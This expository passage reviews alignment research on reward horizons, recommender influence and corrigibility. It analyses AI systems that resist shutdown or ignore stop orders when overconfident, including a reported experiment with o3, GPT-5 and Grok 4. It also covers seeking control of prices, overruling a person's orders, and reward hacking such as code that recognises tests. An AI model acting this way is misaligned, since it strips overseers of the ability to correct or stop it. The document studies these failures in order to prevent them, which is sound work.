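Liang and colleagues want people to see outcomes before they judge, while Farquhar and colleagues want the judgement to be independent of outcomes. To test what happens when it isn't, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval in the loan task with a measured result. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the rewriting model was rewarded for the accuracy of that decision. It soon learned to hint at nationality in a way that the frozen copy picked up. Training was still short-sighted, but rewarding the outcome had restored the incentive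 to pass on such hints.

This danger depends on whether the agent can tamper with the outcome people see. A shopping chatbot cannot change a television's resolution, so showing customers the resolution seems safe. An agent that files its own delivery reports could fake a good outcome, and people judging in hindsight would then reward the fake. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge predictions and to deal with misleading single answers by other means, such as better tools for overseers. But Liang and colleagues' chatbots misled customers within a single conversation, and MONA does not help against reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

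MONA also limits what an agent can discover. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it. MONA does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's estimates are the true future values under that expert's policy, and it is optimal if they are the true values under the best possible policy. Real overseers' estimates will be less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking.

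The method also doesn't guarantee safety, even with perfect training. An agent might take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good by itself, then exploit its new position. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which looking one step ahead leads to a total reward of 91, while looking two steps ahead leads to −91. Lengthening the horizon therefore does not always increase total reward, and they could not prove that shortening it rules out any particular class of reward hacking. They argue that an agent is much less likely to stumble on a harmful plan than to find one by deliberate search, which seems right for plans that need many unusual steps.

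### Influence can grow or shrink with the horizon

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) identifies three ways in which a longer horizon changes a system's incentive to influence its users. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a plan that takes ten steps is out of reach for a system trained to look five steps ahead. It also gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses while changing someone. Finally, it can expose harm that a shorter horizon would hide.

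In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one earns −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Their other example is clickbait, which attracts users at first and then erodes their trust. Suppose a clickbait headline earns 3 and each later visit from the disappointed reader earns 0.5, while honest headlines earn 1 every time. If leaving Bob alone earns 0, the totals compare as follows.

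| Steps counted | Gain from converting Bob | Gain from clickbait over honest headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 800 | −2.5 |

A system with a one-step horizon uses clickbait but leaves Bob alone, while one with a ten-step horizon converts Bob but avoids clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In this example, no horizon from one to ten steps prevents both kinds of influence, because clickbait is worthwhile at horizons of up to five steps and converting Bob is worthwhile at horizons of three or more.

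Carroll and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently long horizon makes influence optimal in a simple class of cases, where the system can irreversibly move a person from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, the one-off loss of reward from making the change becomes negligible as the horizon grows. The theorem assumes that the system scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which is roughly how a recommender trained on clicks works. Under this scoring, Bob's enthusiasm after he is converted counts fully in favour of converting him.

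The choice of horizon can't settle whether reward gained by changing what a person enjoys should count. A good teacher also changes what a pupil enjoys, and the reward calculation can be the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the horizon is a useful but imperfect way to control influence, and that developers have to examine its effects separately for each application.

### Gambling, survival and power

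The horizon also affects how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when some resource runs out. In one example, the agent is an assistant and the resource is a user's patience, which rises and falls with the user's satisfaction. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. An extremely detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise.

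The moderate answer is best for the user, averaging 7 compared with 4.5 for the detailed one. But suppose the user has 10 units of patience left and the conversation has one turn left. The user leaves after any loss of 10 or more, so the assistant bears at most 10 of that loss.

| Answer | Average for the user | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
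| Extremely detailed | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 |

The assistant therefore chooses the detailed answer. Increasing the penalty for a terrible outcome from −100 to −1,000 would make no difference, because the assistant would still count only 10 of that penalty. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the developer would instead have to raise the reward for a safer action, and that this works only if some action can avoid the terrible outcome altogether.

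A longer horizon reverses the preference. With 200 turns to go, each worth about 7, a 5 per cent chance of losing the user reduces expected future reward by roughly 70. If the user has little patience, the assistant then starts with harmless questions and gives substantial answers once the user is more satisfied. In the researchers' calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. If the user has plenty of patience, the assistant gives the answer that is best on average, whatever the horizon. The model assumes one resource, known probabilities and perfect planning, so these thresholds do not transfer to real assistants.

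The longer horizon that stops the gambling also gives the agent a stronger reason to keep itself running. Here that means being careful with a user's patience, but for the same reason an agent could resist shutdown or acquire resources and access for later use. Suppose an assistant could give up 5 units of reward now to gain control of the shop's prices, which would add 0.1 to its reward at every later step. With discount factor γ, that control is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ).

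| γ | Value of control | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | No |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | Yes |

Seeking control becomes worthwhile at a γ of about 0.98, so a modest adjustment to a training setting can decide whether the agent benefits from it. A short horizon deters the agent from seeking power only when the gains take time to outweigh what it gives up. If control of the prices brought in 6 units immediately, an agent with γ = 0 would take it too.

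## Does a system still defer to people when its model of them is wrong?

An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to stop people from switching it off. One proposed remedy is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that it gains by letting them decide. This argument clearly depends on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

### The off-switch game

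*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a system that is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how much a particular action is worth to them. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow the action or switch the system off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose a shopping assistant is about to order shoes that are worth +4 to the shopper if they suit and −2 if they don't, and it thinks the two cases are equally likely. Ordering at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. If the shopper never makes a mistake, asking first is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, because the shopper stops every bad order. If the shopper decides wrongly 30 per cent of the time, asking first is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, still more than ordering at once. At 40 per cent it is worth 0.8, so the assistant orders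 without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person. If the person can make mistakes, the system should defer only when its uncertainty about what the person wants outweighs those mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off.

Now suppose the assistant is wrongly certain that the shoes are worth +4. Waiting seems to be worth 4 times the chance that the shopper allows the order, so ordering at once looks better if there is any chance that the shopper will refuse by mistake. If the shopper says stop, the assistant concludes that the shopper is wrong, because it gives zero probability to the shoes having any other value, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

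Near-certainty has much the same effect. Let p be the probability the assistant gives to −2, and e the shopper's error rate. Waiting is better than ordering at once if

2p(1 − e) > 4(1 − p)e

The left side is the expected loss that a correct refusal prevents, and the right side is the expected gain that a mistaken refusal loses. The same inequality determines whether the assistant obeys a stop order it has already received.

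| Shopper's error rate | Doubt the assistant needs before it defers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 40% | 57% |

One safeguard against missing features conflicts with deference. When Bobu and colleagues' robot can't explain a person's behaviour, it avoids learning a false reward by concluding that the person has a low β, meaning that their choices are a noisy guide to what they want. In the off-switch game, a low β is a reason to overrule that person.

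### How data can make a learner sure of something false

Deference needs doubt, and data remove doubt whether or not the truth is on the learner's list. Suppose a shopper chooses by colour and so buys the cushioned shoe half the time. The learner considers only two hypotheses, that the shopper buys it 60 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time. After 100 visits with 50 cushioned purchases, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by

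(0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 800

After 200 visits with the same split, the factor is about 630,000. The learner is then almost certain of a hypothesis that is false.

In general, the log odds in favour of the better hypothesis grow on average by KL(truth, worse hypothesis) − KL(truth, better hypothesis) with each independent observation. The learner therefore becomes confident in whichever hypothesis diverges least from the truth, however large that divergence is. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't reveal this problem. A separate check could, since 100 cushioned purchases in 200 visits is nearly three standard deviations below the 120 that the favoured hypothesis predicts.

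### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about the wrong things does not help make a system defer to people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a system tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is from the person's actions. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. In 10 per cent of systems, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54.

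A faulty system still can't tell which case it is in, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. No order can change its choice, because the risky action isn't bad under any of its hypotheses. The −50 occurs 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can offset.

An off switch doesn't help if the system is free to ignore it, because a faulty system has no reason to use it. If the system has to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys. The average is then 0.9. But if a faulty system can bypass the switch and reach the risky outcome, the average becomes negative again. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down also fails, because systems that work properly would shut down to get it too.

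### Missing features, extra features and misjudged people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step. The robot uses the orders so far to infer how much weight the person gives each feature on a list. It then takes the action that scores best under that estimate, even if the person ordered something else. If its model is correct, the best such robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational.

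In one set of simulations, a robot whose model of a person's preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes earned less reward than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included superfluous features was more obedient than one with the correct features, and still earned more reward than the blindly obedient one.

A robot can disobey a person because its model lacks a feature the person cares about. Suppose three shoes score 1, 2 and 3 on both cushioning and cheapness, and the shopper orders the middle one for its colour. No weighting of cushioning and cheapness makes the middle shoe the single best choice, so a robot that knows only those features will overrule the first order it receives.

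If a robot uses maximum likelihood, a wrong estimate of the person's rationality, β, leaves its actions unchanged, much as in Skalse and Abate's theorem. A Bayesian robot, which does best when the model is correct, is more sensitive to this error because β determines how much the person's orders count against its prior beliefs.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions almost always match. If they often differ, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the long-run performance of robots with the right ones.

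Carey found a case in which a robot passes this kind of test even though its model of the world is wrong. The model treats two different actions as one, and whenever the robot chooses that action, it performs the worse version. The person always orders the better version, so the robot appears to predict every order perfectly. If the better version is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders once the test is over.

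Language models don't explicitly do these calculations, but they can also fail to defer when they misunderstand a request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which a message warned models solving mathematics problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it, though the task involved no serious harm and newer models may behave differently.

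### When neither side sees everything

Deference can fail even if nobody's model is wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the person knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which of two types of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

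| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

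If the assistant could say which type of code it had, always waiting would earn 2. But giving people more information does not always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions, the best assistant waited less often when the person knew the full version number instead of only its first digit.

### What the remedies cost

Milli and colleagues' results are a reason to give the learner more features than it probably needs. However, Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers would need approximations. An error in those could remove the uncertainty that makes the system defer. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof also limits how broad the model of human error can be.

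A designer could instead build in some doubt that data cannot remove. Suppose the assistant must always start with at least a 1 in 1,000 probability that an order is harmful, and the shopper errs 10 per cent of the time. Each independent instruction to stop multiplies the odds of harm by nine, so the assistant defers after four of them. An assistant with no doubt would never defer. But if the same misunderstanding lies behind all four instructions, they provide little more evidence than one.

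The minimum doubt would have to be about 18 per cent to make the assistant obey the first stop order. If the true risk is only 1 per cent, waiting then earns 3.56 on average instead of 3.94, because of mistaken refusals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, and the loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from.

Carey prefers obedience that does not depend on inference. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, would detect shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The rest of the system would also need an incentive not to remove or avoid the module, which is harder to provide.

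### Building deference into the objective

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives such an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval.

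Suppose the assistant gains an extra 5 for waiting and loses 5 for acting alone. The assistant that is wrongly certain that ordering is worth +4 then expects 4 − 5 = −1 from ordering at once. It expects at least 5 from waiting, even if it is sure that the shopper will refuse. It therefore waits, however unreliable it thinks the shopper is.

The drawback is that the system asks for approval every time, and the result is only as good as the person's decisions. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can still be harmful on average. In the shoe example with equal odds, this happens if the shopper errs more than two-thirds of the time.

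Nayebi also proves upper limits on how often a system fails when it has learned these objectives imperfectly. For a single decision, the limit is proportional to the learning error. But that error has to be small in every possible situation, including those absent from the training data, so the result still relies on an assumption much like realizability.

The guarantee for repeated decisions is much weaker. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all five weights. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so the conditions can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. A system with such a low γ is extremely short-sighted. With γ = 0.1 and the same error, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 11 times as large for two rounds as for one, and about 11,000 times as large for five.

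Other proposals change what the system cares about. Elliott Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this works without the agent being uncertain about the objective. Thorstad objects that it can make agents much less useful. If a two-step run yields one coin and a five-step run yields 100, an agent trained this way still chooses each about half the time and averages about 50 coins. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. This doesn't rely on uncertainty either, but it makes the system's deference depend on those rewards.

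### Agreement without a shared starting point

CIRL also assumes that the person and the system have the same prior beliefs. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, people and AI systems with different priors exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by at most a small amount ε.

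Nayebi proves that they can always reach such agreement, but with M objectives and N participants, some cases require communication on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. For the method Nayebi proves will work, the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and a task described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

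This result drops the assumption of a shared prior but keeps realizability, because the states each participant considers possible always include the true one. It also assumes that participants know how the others' information divides up the possibilities. If the true reward were part of the state, the faulty system in Carey's example would violate realizability, because it has already ruled that reward out.
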